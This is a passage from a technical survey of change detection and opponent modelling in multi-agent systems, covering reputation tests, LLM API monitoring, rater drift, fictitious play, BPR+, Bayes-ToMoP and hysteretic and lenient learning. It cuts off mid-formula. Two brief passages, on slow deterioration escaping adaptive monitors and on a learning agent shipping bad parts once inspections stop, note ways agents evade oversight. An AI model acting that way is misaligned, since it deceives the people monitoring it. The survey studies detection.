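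Their later method, RaPTaR (Reacting and Predicting in Trust and Reputation), replaces the comparison of averages with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of outcomes in the two parts. It starts looking for a split at the recent end of the window, so after a gradual change it keeps only the newest evidence. It also records how long each pattern of behavior lasted and which one followed, so it can predict a change such as a seasonal slump before it begins.

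Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, tested RaPTaR on simulated networks of 20 to 500 agents. The agents belonged to three known groups, and everyone in a group changed at the same time, so a buyer could pool its experience with all the members of a group. In a fully connected network of 20 agents using the Beta model, the average value of an interaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.590 to 0.599 with RaPTaR, 0.578 with the best forgetting factor they tried and 0.564 with the best fixed window. The advantage was much smaller in networks where most agents had only a few possible partners, because a better estimate is less useful to a buyer with few partners to choose from.

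RaPTaR's sensitivity setting, α, is roughly the chance that a single comparison reports a change when there is none. RaPTaR performed at least as well with α at 0.8 as at 0.05. At 0.8 it must have discarded a lot of good evidence, which suggests to me that some of the benefit comes from having a short memory rather than from dating changes accurately. Player and Griffiths tried no forgetting factor below 0.9 and no fixed window shorter than 50, and in both cases the shortest memory they tried did best with the Beta model. An even shorter one might have done better.

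RaPTaR had no significant advantage over a forgetting factor of 0.9 when combined with TRAVOS, a reputation system that gives more weight to witnesses whose past reports were accurate. It also did less well when behavior changed without a repeating pattern. Its poor results in the comparison by Parhizkar and colleagues may partly reflect a setting that didn't suit it. The sellers had no groups for RaPTaR to pool, and each outcome was either a success or a failure, whereas RaPTaR's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is meant for continuous scores.

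### Discounts that tune themselves

The self-tuning discount proposed by Wang and colleagues falls between steady discounting and a test, since it adapts to the agent's behavior but never declares that a change has happened. After each new batch of outcomes, it scores the accuracy of the history:

$$q = 1 - \sqrt{(a - \mu)^2 + v}$$

Here *a* is the agent's past success rate, and μ and *v* are the mean and variance of the Beta distribution for the new batch alone. If the past rate is 80%, a batch with eight successes in ten gives a q of 0.87, while a batch with two successes in ten gives 0.44. These scores feed into a running measure of how far to trust the history, which replaces a fixed forgetting factor.

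Wang and colleagues compared this self-tuning discount with no discounting and with the full range of fixed discounts on six simulated kinds of behavior. For an agent that usually behaved well but occasionally didn't, the self-tuning discount beat every fixed one. For an agent that alternated between good and bad behavior every two steps, every method had a typical error of about 0.5, because the agent had switched again by the time a method adjusted.

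They also predicted each rating of five Amazon sellers from that seller's earlier ratings. The sellers had between 60 and 452 ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed discount. The fixed discount was chosen in hindsight, so matching it without tuning is useful. But an error of 0.34 is more than one star on Amazon's five-star scale, and five sellers are too few to show that the small difference would hold elsewhere.

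### A probability for every possible date

Bayesian online change-point detection assigns a probability to each possible date of the agent's latest change, and to there having been no change, whereas the methods above use a single account of the past. Each date has its own Beta model, which counts only the outcomes since that date. When a new outcome arrives, probability shifts toward the dates whose models predicted it better. The overall estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

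Suppose the supplier has 200 successes and then fails once, and that there is a 1% chance of a change before any given dealing. For simplicity, the only possibilities are that nothing has changed or that the supplier changed just before the failure. The old model gave a failure a probability of 1/202. A fresh model, with no data, gives it 1/2. The odds of a change are therefore 0.01 × 1/2 to 0.99 × 1/202, or about even. A second failure would raise the probability of a change to nearly 99%, while a success would lower it to about 26%.

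The estimate moves just as quickly, falling from 0.995 to about 0.66 after the first failure and recovering to about 0.86 if the next delivery is good. This version needs no alarm threshold and allows for uncertainty about when the agent changed. But the user has to assume how often agents change, and the computer has to update many models after every transaction unless it drops those for unlikely dates.

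### Too few outcomes, slow changes and mixed tasks

Many records are too short for any of these tests. On Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace where traders rate one another, the median trader has two ratings. Butt calculated how well the best possible detector could do with two ratings if it knew exactly how often honest and dishonest traders receive positive ones. Against attackers who behave well most of the time, its F1 score could not exceed 0.451. F1 combines the share of flagged traders who are dishonest with the share of dishonest traders who get flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. This limit applies only to detectors that look at nothing but each trader's own ratings, so a detector that also used information from elsewhere in the network could score higher.

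Butt's cumulative-sum test assumes a success rate of 0.9 before a change and 0.7 after it, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches 3. Each negative rating adds 1.10 to the sum, so a trader with only two ratings can't trigger the alarm, even if both are negative. Butt combined the test with a moving average of ratings and inserted simulated attackers into the real network. The combination ranked a random honest trader above a random attacker about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler moving average.

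A buyer with access to the underlying AI model can sometimes test it directly instead of waiting for more transactions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible choices. The checks found 37 suspected changes. Two providers that the researchers contacted declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider might make, such as further training, compression or new standing instructions. Direct checks can detect these changes without waiting for a bad delivery, but they don't show whether the agent has become less reliable.

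Gradual change is hard to detect even with plenty of data. The Page-Hinkley test compares an agent with its own average, which falls as the agent's performance declines. If a supplier's success rate fell steadily from 95% to 85%, starting with its first dealing, it would never be more than five points below its average, which is within the tolerance δ. A fixed baseline would catch the decline, but would also flag an agent that was legitimately learning. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found this trade-off in simulations of groups of AI agents. They also proved that an agent that deteriorates slowly enough can go undetected when the baseline is adaptive, and they conjecture that no monitor can avoid the trade-off.

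A change can also be confined to one kind of task. Suppose the supplier's success rate falls to 60% on custom parts, which make up a tenth of its orders, and stays at 95% on everything else. The overall rate is still 91.5%, too high for the cumulative-sum test above to detect the change. A separate test for custom parts would detect it after about nine custom orders, or about 90 orders in all. Player and Griffiths had a similar problem when their software grouped agents that behaved differently, which made it harder to detect a change in only one kind of agent. Separate tests are slower to detect a change that affects every task, so it makes sense to run an overall test too.

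### When the raters change

All of these tests assume that a good outcome means the same thing throughout the record. If the outcomes are ratings, they may fall because the raters have become stricter rather than because the agent has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated the two explanations by studying ratings of AI models that had not changed.

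Chen and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two language models whose names are hidden until after the vote. Voters can prefer one answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions, and compared votes on the same pair at different times. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

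A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later also started out stricter. The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. However, they couldn't read the questions, and they identified voters by network address, which more than one person may share. Their data also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

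A reputation system that tracked these ratings would have been misleading, because 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes to study separately appeared to get significantly worse. Raters can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labor market where average feedback rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

Comparisons were much more stable than absolute verdicts. In 2024, among voters who picked a winner, the share choosing the stronger model showed no trend. To correct a model's ratings, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift in standards from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the shift. This cut the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

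A buyer whose inspectors grade deliveries could make the same correction by regularly having them regrade a few saved parts without knowing which ones they are. If grades fall for both the saved parts and new deliveries, the inspectors have probably become stricter. If grades fall only for new deliveries, the supplier has probably changed.

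## Modelling opponents who switch strategies

Detecting a change is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Game theorists and AI researchers build opponent models, which predict another player's next move so that an agent can choose the best response. "Opponent" here means any other player, including a partner.

### Fictitious play and its discounted form

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is among the simplest opponent models. The learner counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those shares as the probabilities for the next move, and plays the best response. The discounted form applies a forgetting factor *r* to the counts:

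$$\text{count}(a) \leftarrow r \times \text{count}(a) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the opponent just played } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With r = 1, this is ordinary fictitious play.

*Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* (Munoz de Cote and Jennings, 2010) analyzes a game with the payoffs below. The players could be a smuggler, who takes one of two roads each night, and a guard, who can watch only one. The table lists the smuggler's payoff first.

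| | Guard watches road 1 | Guard watches road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggler takes road 1** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Smuggler takes road 2** | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |

The guard does better watching road 1 if the smuggler takes it more than four sevenths of the time. Suppose the smuggler takes road 1 for 200 nights and then moves to road 2 for good. A guard using ordinary fictitious play keeps watching road 1 for another 150 nights, because it still makes up at least four sevenths of the smuggler's past choices, and loses 2 each night. With r = 0.9, the guard switches to road 2 after six nights.

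The faster guard does worse when the smuggler's strategy stays the same. If the smuggler has a 70% chance of taking road 1 each night, the guard should always watch road 1. But the discounted estimate varies so much that the guard watches the wrong road on roughly a tenth of nights.

### Two known types of opponent

A learner that already knows which strategies an opponent might use can react quickly without relying on a short memory. Suppose an opponent is either a cooperator, who cooperates 95% of the time, or a defector, who cooperates 10% of the time. The learner initially assigns the two types equal probability, then sees 50 cooperations in a row.

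Each cooperation is 9.5 times as likely from a cooperator as from a defector, so 50 cooperations raise the odds in favor of a cooperator to 9.5^50. Each defection is 18 times as likely from a defector (90% against 5%), so it divides the odds by 18. If the model assumes opponents never switch, it takes about 39 defections to bring the odds back to even.

Now suppose the model allows a probability *h* that the opponent switches type before each round. If *p* is the current probability that the opponent is a cooperator, the probability for the next round is

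$$p' = (1 - h)\,p + h\,(1 - p)$$

and if the opponent then defects, Bayes' rule gives

$$p = \frac{0.05\,p'}{0.05\,p' + 0.90\,(1 - p')}$$

The table shows the probability that the opponent is a cooperator under three assumptions about switching.

| Moves seen | Never switches | h = 0.1% | h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cooperations | nearly 100% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Then one defection | nearly 100% | 98% | 71% |
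| Then a second | nearly 100% | 72% | 12% |
| Then a third | nearly 100% | 13% | under 1% |

Even a tiny chance of switching makes a large difference, because it stops the model from ever becoming certain. The exact value of *h* matters much less: cutting it from 2% to 0.1% delays the reaction by only about one defection, since one defection changes the odds by a factor of 18.

A learner using the 2% model can overreact to noise. A cooperator that never changes will still defect twice in a row by accident about once every 420 rounds, and the learner will then put the chance that it is a cooperator at only 12%. These false alarms are a minor problem if real switches come every 50 rounds, as the model assumes, but they outnumber real switches by more than two to one if those come every 1,000 rounds. Two cooperations in a row would bring the estimate back to 93%, provided the learner hasn't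 already retaliated or stopped interacting with it.

### Learning a strategy and starting again

The two-type model needs someone to supply the types. It also treats each move as a random draw, as fictitious play does, although many strategies respond to what the other player did. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* gives the example of an opponent that cooperates at random a quarter of the time and then switches to tit for tat. Fictitious play always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response to any fixed probability of cooperation. This works against the random opponent, but against tit for tat it soon earns only 1 a round, while steady cooperation would earn 3.

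A Markov decision process, or MDP, can represent an opponent whose strategy responds to the learner's moves. It lists the possible situations and, for each action in each situation, the reward and the chance of each next situation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situations can be the four possible combinations of the players' last moves. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the learner can estimate the MDP by counting what follows each action in each situation, then calculate the best long-run plan.

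*An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) explains MDP-CL, an algorithm that relearns its model of an opponent whenever the opponent's behavior appears to have changed. "CL" stands for continuous learning. The user supplies the features that define a situation, a window of *w* rounds and a threshold. MDP-CL plays at random for *w* rounds, learns a model of the opponent and starts using the best plan against that model. It then learns a second model from later play and compares the two every *w* rounds. If they differ by more than the threshold, it discards both and returns to random play.

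MDP-CL can't react between comparisons, and the best window and threshold depend on the game and the opponent. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER ("drift based on error rate"), which checks its model every round instead. DriftER learns an MDP, uses it to predict the next situation and records whether the prediction was right. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. A correct prediction lowers the top of the interval and a wrong one raises it. If the top rises *n* times in a row, DriftER concludes that the opponent has switched and learns a new model.

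DriftER is guaranteed to identify a switch with probability 1 − δ if the opponent makes a random mistake with probability at most ε each round and *n* is about log δ / log ε. The formula sets εⁿ equal to δ, the chance that *n* mistakes in a row are all accidents. With mistakes 5% of the time and n = 3, that chance is about one in 8,000. The guarantee covers how reliable an alarm is, but not how soon it will come. If the old model is still right 60% of the time after a switch, it takes about 24 rounds on average for three errors in a row to occur. The proof also assumes that the opponent doesn't switch while DriftER is learning.

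In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues compared DriftER and MDP-CL in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market. They used an earlier DriftER rule, which required only *m* rises in the last *n* rounds. A rival buyer bid up to 20 for energy, then raised its limit to 34 after 100 hourly rounds. The learner could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so three of its bids beat the rival before the switch and only one afterward. Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33 rounds to detect the switch and MDP-CL took 85.

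DriftER's faster detection did not clearly increase its profit, which averaged 253, compared with 261 for MDP-CL. Both learners' profits varied a lot between runs. When the rival's bids also fluctuated at random, the two learners again earned about the same (256 and 260), but the rival earned 229 against DriftER and 306 against MDP-CL.

### Switches that the learner's own behavior hides

A learner can miss a switch because its own play never reveals the difference between the old strategy and the new one. Suppose the opponent always defects, a strategy called Bully, and the learner correctly defects too. If the opponent changes to tit for tat, it will copy the learner and keep defecting. DriftER's predictions stay correct, and no test on past outcomes can detect the switch. Both players keep earning 1 per round, although they could earn 3 each by cooperating.

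The remedy, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call drift exploration, is to keep trying other actions occasionally, even after finding the best plan. One cooperative move would show whether the opponent now reciprocates. But each exploratory move gives up some reward, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that it can also provoke the opponent into changing strategy.

For a buyer that has dropped a bad supplier, drift exploration would mean placing a small order now and then.

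### Keeping a library of old models

MDP-CL and DriftER both discard the old model after a switch, so they have to relearn a strategy if the opponent returns to it. Bayesian policy reuse (BPR) instead keeps a library of policies. BPR was designed for a single agent facing different tasks, and *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to opponents under the name BPR+.

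The library contains a set of opponent strategies, the best plan against each, and the distribution of rewards each plan earns against each strategy. BPR+ starts with a probability for every strategy. Each round it chooses a plan and uses the resulting reward to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It keeps every probability above zero, for the same reason that the two-type example includes a 2% chance of switching.

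BPR+ can also add strategies to its library. If recent rewards have been improbable under every known strategy for several rounds (seven in the experiments), it treats the opponent's strategy as new. It then explores, learns an MDP, computes the best plan and simulates the missing combinations of plans and strategies to complete the library. Like DriftER, it assumes that the opponent doesn't change strategy while it is learning.

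The experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of the usual 5. The opponent used Bully, tit for tat or Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. The opponent switched strategies once, halfway through 100 rounds. BPR+ had prior information about all three strategies but not about when the switch would come. The main comparison was with a variant of MDP-CL that also had prior information about the strategies. The table gives the average reward per round.

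| Opponent's switch | Best possible | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | MDP-CL variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to tit for tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Tit for tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| Pavlov to tit for tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.81 |
| Average of all six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

Drift exploration raised the reward by 0.68 per round when the opponent's switch would otherwise have been invisible, and lowered it by 0.05 when the switch would have been visible anyway. BPR+ detected the change from tit for tat to Bully within three rounds, while the MDP-CL variant needed more than 30 to reach the best reward. BPR+ sometimes confused Pavlov with tit for tat, because the two behave identically as long as both players cooperate, but this did not reduce its reward.

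The library's value is clearest in a longer game where BPR+ started without Bully in its library. The opponent first used Bully at round 100, and BPR+ took until about round 160 to detect and learn it. When the opponent returned to Bully at round 300, BPR+ found the right plan in about three rounds. The advantage was smaller when BPR+ started with an empty library and the opponent changed at random every 200 rounds. BPR+ averaged 2.17 a round over 2,000 rounds, compared with 2.11 for the MDP-CL variant and a best possible score of 2.32.

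If a learner can see its opponent's actions, it can recognize a strategy more directly from them than from rewards. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPS-DeMo, an algorithm that keeps a running error for each stored strategy. The less likely an action is under a strategy, the more it adds to that strategy's error. The algorithm subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness and keeps the total from falling below zero, much like a separate cumulative-sum test for every strategy. When the error of the currently assumed strategy reaches a limit, the algorithm switches to the strategy with the smallest error.

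Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a grid where two predators had to catch two prey, and one predator changed its target every 100 steps. The other predator earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode with OPS-DeMo and 60.1 with a single policy trained to cope with the switching. With a stricter error allowance, OPS-DeMo detected switches sooner but was more likely to raise false alarms. However, both strategies were already in its library, and it cannot learn new ones.

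An old model is worth storing mainly if the behavior it describes is likely to return, as it is for the agent with a "do-not-disturb" mode. Even if a supplier has permanently retired its old sales agent, the model might still be useful because other suppliers might run the same software. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers (2017) study a learner that meets randomly chosen opponents for short periods without seeing who they are. A library of models suits this situation because the learner can match an opponent's behavior to a stored model without knowing the opponent's identity.

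Storing strategies also has drawbacks. BPR+ needs a reward distribution for every pairing of plan and strategy, so with one plan per strategy, 3 strategies require 9 distributions and 24 require 576. Similar strategies are also harder to tell apart. If old behavior rarely returns, it is simpler to detect the change and learn afresh. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a general method for doing this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It adds a change detector to any algorithm designed for rewards that stay the same, and needs no advance information about how the rewards will change.

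### Exploiting a predictable learner

An opponent that knows how the learner forms its beliefs can exploit them. Munoz de Cote and Jennings show how to do this against fictitious play. In their game, the smuggler can track the guard's counts, work out which road the guard will watch and take the other. Over each seven nights, the smuggler takes road 1 four times and road 2 three times, which keeps the guard's estimate close to the point of indifference. The guard is right about how often the smuggler uses each road but still watches the wrong one on six nights out of seven. On the other night, the guard is indifferent and chooses at random. The smuggler earns about 1.79 a night, compared with 0.29 if both sides played the equilibrium.

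Forgetting earlier nights doesn't protect the guard. If the guard remembers only the last two nights, the smuggler can repeat the sequence road 1, road 1, road 2 and earn 2 every night.

The two-type model has a similar weakness. Suppose the learner cooperates whenever the opponent is more likely to be a cooperator than a defector, and the opponent defects every third round. Even if the model allows a 2% chance of switching, its estimated probability that the opponent is a cooperator never falls below about 66%, because two cooperations offset each defection. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for defecting against a cooperator), the opponent earns 3.67 a round and the learner earns 2. A model that rules out switching does even worse, because its estimated probability of a cooperator keeps rising over time. Both models fail because neither type fits an opponent who cooperates two thirds of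 the time, so the learner needs a check for unfamiliar behavior, like the one in BPR+.

The guard can avoid exploitation by watching road 1 on a random four sevenths of nights. The smuggler then earns 0.29 a night on average, whatever they do. But this guard does no better against a careless smuggler who always takes the same road.

Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, suggests a compromise. The learner starts with the equilibrium strategy, tests whether the opponent is also playing it, and tries to exploit the opponent only if the test indicates that they aren't. The test checks the order of moves as well as their frequencies. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors forever uses each move a third of the time, just as the equilibrium strategy does, but anyone who notices the order can win every round.

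Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected random, evenly balanced play for 195 of them. Of those, 27 had unusual move frequencies and 178 had a detectable pattern in the order of their moves (ten had both). A learner that only counted moves would have missed most of the predictable players. But the test assumes a fixed target strategy, and the proposed procedure runs it only once. An opponent could therefore play randomly until the test was over and then change.

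### Opponents that predict the learner

BPR+ assumes that an opponent switches among fixed strategies for reasons unrelated to the learner. An opponent might instead use BPR itself, predicting the learner's next plan and choosing the best reply. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) presents Bayes-ToMoP, which is designed for this case. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.

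Bayes-ToMoP starts with libraries of its own plans and the opponent's strategies, and with the rewards that each combination gives both players. It maintains two beliefs, one about which strategy the opponent is using and another about which plan the opponent expects from the learner. Before each game, it does the following:

1. It uses the second belief to work out which strategy the opponent would consider best.
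2. It combines this prediction with the first belief, giving the prediction a weight between 0 and 1.
3. It chooses the plan that does best against the combination.

After the game, the agent updates both beliefs from the rewards. It raises the weight on its prediction while its win rate stays steady or rises, and lowers it when the win rate falls. If the win rate drops below a threshold, the agent uses only the first belief. If the win rate stays low across all its plans, the agent treats the opponent's strategy as unknown and learns it, again assuming that the opponent does not switch strategies.

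Yang and colleagues tested several algorithms in a simple soccer game on a seven-by-seven grid, where the opponent had six ways to approach the goal. The table gives the share of games each algorithm won. Deep BPR+ is a neural-network version that also uses the opponent's past behavior.

| Algorithm | Opponent uses BPR | Opponent switches at random | Opponent does both at different times |
|---|---|---|---|
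| BPR | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP's extra reasoning is a slight handicap against an opponent that switches strategies at random, because the agent takes longer to detect that the opponent isn't trying to predict it. Bayes-ToMoP wins nearly every game against an opponent that uses BPR, while BPR only breaks even against the same opponent.

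Yang and colleagues also prove that Bayes-ToMoP will eventually identify any opponent strategy in its library with probability 1. But the proof sets no limit on how many games this takes, and it treats the opponent's strategy as fixed in the meantime. The method also depends on knowing the opponent's rewards. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the learner can infer them from its own, but a buyer usually can't see a supplier's profits.

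Bayes-ToMoP's advantage comes from reasoning one step further than its opponent. When Yang and colleagues had it play a copy of itself, neither side gained an advantage. Another level of reasoning might restore the advantage until the opponent also added one.

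## When agents learn from each other at the same time

Most methods for tracking an opponent assume that its behavior stays fixed while the learner studies it. When both agents are learning, each one's learning changes the behavior that the other is trying to learn. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, researchers call this the moving-target problem. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent's best policy (its rule for choosing actions) changes as the other agents' policies change.

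### Two learners that keep missing each other

*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) describes a game in which two agents each choose action a or b. Both earn 10 if they choose the same action and nothing if they don't. Suppose they can't communicate, both use fictitious play, and agent 1 initially expects its partner to play a while agent 2 expects b. The table shows these expectations as starting counts in round 1.

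| Round | Agent 1's counts of its partner's moves | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2's counts of its partner's moves | Agent 2 plays | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: 1, b: 0.5 | a | a: 0.5, b: 1 | b | 0 |
| 2 | a: 1, b: 1.5 | b | a: 1.5, b: 1 | a | 0 |
| 3 | a: 2, b: 1.5 | a | a: 1.5, b: 2 | b | 0 |

The agents never match, however long they play. Each agent's record of the other is accurate, and in the long run it shows a partner that plays each action half the time. A forgetting factor wouldn't help, because the agents would still swap actions at the same time. If agent 2 had stopped learning after the first round, agent 1's switch to b would have earned them both 10. The switch was sensible given agent 1's evidence, but agent 2 switched for the same reason, which made that evidence out of date. Engineers who train both agents can make them take turns learning, but agents with different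 owners usually can't arrange that.

An occasional random move would break this deadlock, but random moves also confuse the other agents. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, consider teammates that see only their own actions and rewards. If an action's reward drops, such an agent can't tell whether a teammate has changed its policy, a teammate has tried a different action once, or the game itself is random. If each of ten agents explores 5% of the time, at least one is exploring in about 40% of rounds. Teammates that adapt too quickly to a single exploratory move can set off a chain of unnecessary changes.

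### Experience of partners that no longer exist

Many reinforcement learners also store past experiences and keep training on them. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the total future reward that each action should lead to in each situation. The agent saves its experiences in a replay memory and trains the network on random samples from it. This gets more use out of each experience and keeps the network from fitting only the latest events.

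When several agents learn this way at once, the replay memory fills up with experiences of partners that have since changed their behavior. An attack stored in memory might have failed only because a teammate was still moving at random. To avoid relying on old data, one early system from 2016 turned replay off, and another from 2017 kept only a short window of recent experiences. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) looked for ways to keep the old experiences and correct for the changes since.

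Their first remedy gives each experience an importance weight, which compares how likely the teammates' actions are now with how likely they were then:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi^{\text{now}}(u_i \mid s_i)}{\pi^{\text{then}}(u_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(y_i - Q(s_i, a_i)\big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation, $u_i$ the teammates' actions and $a_i$ the agent's own action. Training reduces the loss, which measures the gap between the network's estimate $Q$ and a target $y_i$ (the reward received plus the estimated value of what came next). If a teammate had a 50% chance of retreating when the agent stored the experience and has a 5% chance now, the importance weight is 0.1. If the chance has risen to 90%, the weight is 1.8. The weight therefore depends on how much the teammates have changed, while a forgetting factor depends only on the age of the evidence.

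The second remedy, called a fingerprint, adds two numbers to the network's input: how far training had progressed and how often the agents were exploring at the time. The network can then learn that the same situation is worth less with unskilled teammates early in training than with skilled ones later.

Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in StarCraft, a combat video game. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only that marine's surroundings. Teams of three or five fought equal numbers of marines run by the game's own AI. Agents without replay did poorly throughout, and agents with ordinary replay always did better, even though much of the stored experience was stale. The fingerprint greatly improved agents whose networks received only the current observation. Importance weights helped those agents slightly, and combining the two remedies added nothing.

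The weights did little because the agents became more predictable as they explored less. Their current policies gave most old actions a probability near zero, so only a few experiences still had much influence. The fingerprint kept every experience in use. Neither remedy helped three-marine teams whose networks kept information from earlier in a battle, because that information included teammates' random-looking movements, which already showed that an experience came from early in training.

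*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another approach, training all the agents on experiences from the same period. All three methods suit engineers who train the whole team. A purchasing agent doesn't know the probabilities behind a supplier's past or present choices, so it can't calculate importance weights. It could approximate a fingerprint by recording the supplier's software version with each delivery.

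### Making allowances for a partner that is still learning

Old experience can do lasting damage if it makes a good action look bad. In another of Wei and Luke's games, two agents choose among three actions and each receive the reward shown. The last column gives the average reward when the partner chooses at random.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
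| **Agent plays a** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| **Agent plays b** | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| **Agent plays c** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.3 |

Early in training, when both agents choose more or less at random, action a has the worst average payoff and c the best. Agents that go by averages tend to settle on c and earn 7 each instead of 10. The averages are accurate for a random partner, but the partner's behavior changes as it learns. If the partner played a more than about 39% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other actions, a would become the better choice, but two agents that have both stopped playing a will never discover this.

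Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, reason that a bad result may be the partner's fault, so an agent should learn less from it than from a good one. Their method has two learning rates, with β smaller than α. After an action with estimated value $Q$ brings a reward $r$, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,(r - Q) & \text{if } r \ge Q \\ Q + \beta\,(r - Q) & \text{if } r < Q \end{cases}$$

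With their settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a result above the current estimate raises it ten times as far as an equally large shortfall lowers it. In the three-action game with a random partner, the estimates would hover around 8.3 for a, 5.4 for b and 6.3 for c, so the agent would prefer a.

Matignon and colleagues tested the method on a harder game with three actions and severe penalties for some mismatches. Two hysteretic learners ended on the best pair of actions in 99.5% of 3,000 trials, compared with 12.1% for ordinary Q-learning. Agents that ignored bad results altogether did so in 95.8%. But in a game with two equally good pairs of actions, those agents succeeded in only 50.6% of trials, because they never learned to avoid a mismatch. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 99.8%.

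MiniRep's recent record changes more after bad results than after good ones, which makes sense when an agent may be getting worse. Hysteretic learning, which has the opposite bias, suits a partner that is probably getting better.

Permanent optimism can mislead an agent when rewards are random, because it remembers the lucky results. Lenient learning therefore starts out optimistic and gradually shifts toward ordinary averages. Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as

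$$\text{chance of ignoring a bad result} = 1 - e^{-KT}$$

where *K* is a constant and *T*, the "temperature", falls as the agent gains experience with an action in a given situation. With K = 2 and a starting temperature of 1, the agent ignores 86% of bad results at first, but only 18% once the temperature has fallen to 0.1.

In one of their tests, two agents had to carry an object together to one of two drop zones. The first zone always gave a reward of 0.8. The second gave 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.76. Hysteretic learners settled on the better first zone in only 42.5% of 40 runs. One version of lenient learning did so in 75% of runs, and the best-tuned version did so in all of them.

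Hysteretic and lenient learning both assume that the partner has the same goal and will improve. Even a partner with the same goal can be hard to coordinate with if it learns differently. Wei and Luke cite a 2006 study by Sullivan and colleagues in which lenient learners coordinated easily with each other but had difficulty with partners that used other algorithms. If a supplier profits from shipping bad parts, a lenient buyer will keep excusing deliveries that the supplier doesn't intend to improve.

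### Anticipating the other agent's next update

A record of what a learner has done doesn't show what it will learn next. Suppose the purchasing agent has inspected 200 deliveries, all good, from a sales agent that learns from its profits. If the inspections stop, the sales agent may ship a few bad parts, find that its profits don't fall and start shipping more of them. The purchasing agent can't predict this from the 200 deliveries alone. It also needs a model of how the sales agent changes.

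Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that includes such a model. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner about to take one learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. Agent 2's predicted step, with learning rate η, is

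$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}$$

and agent 1 tries to maximize its reward after that step:

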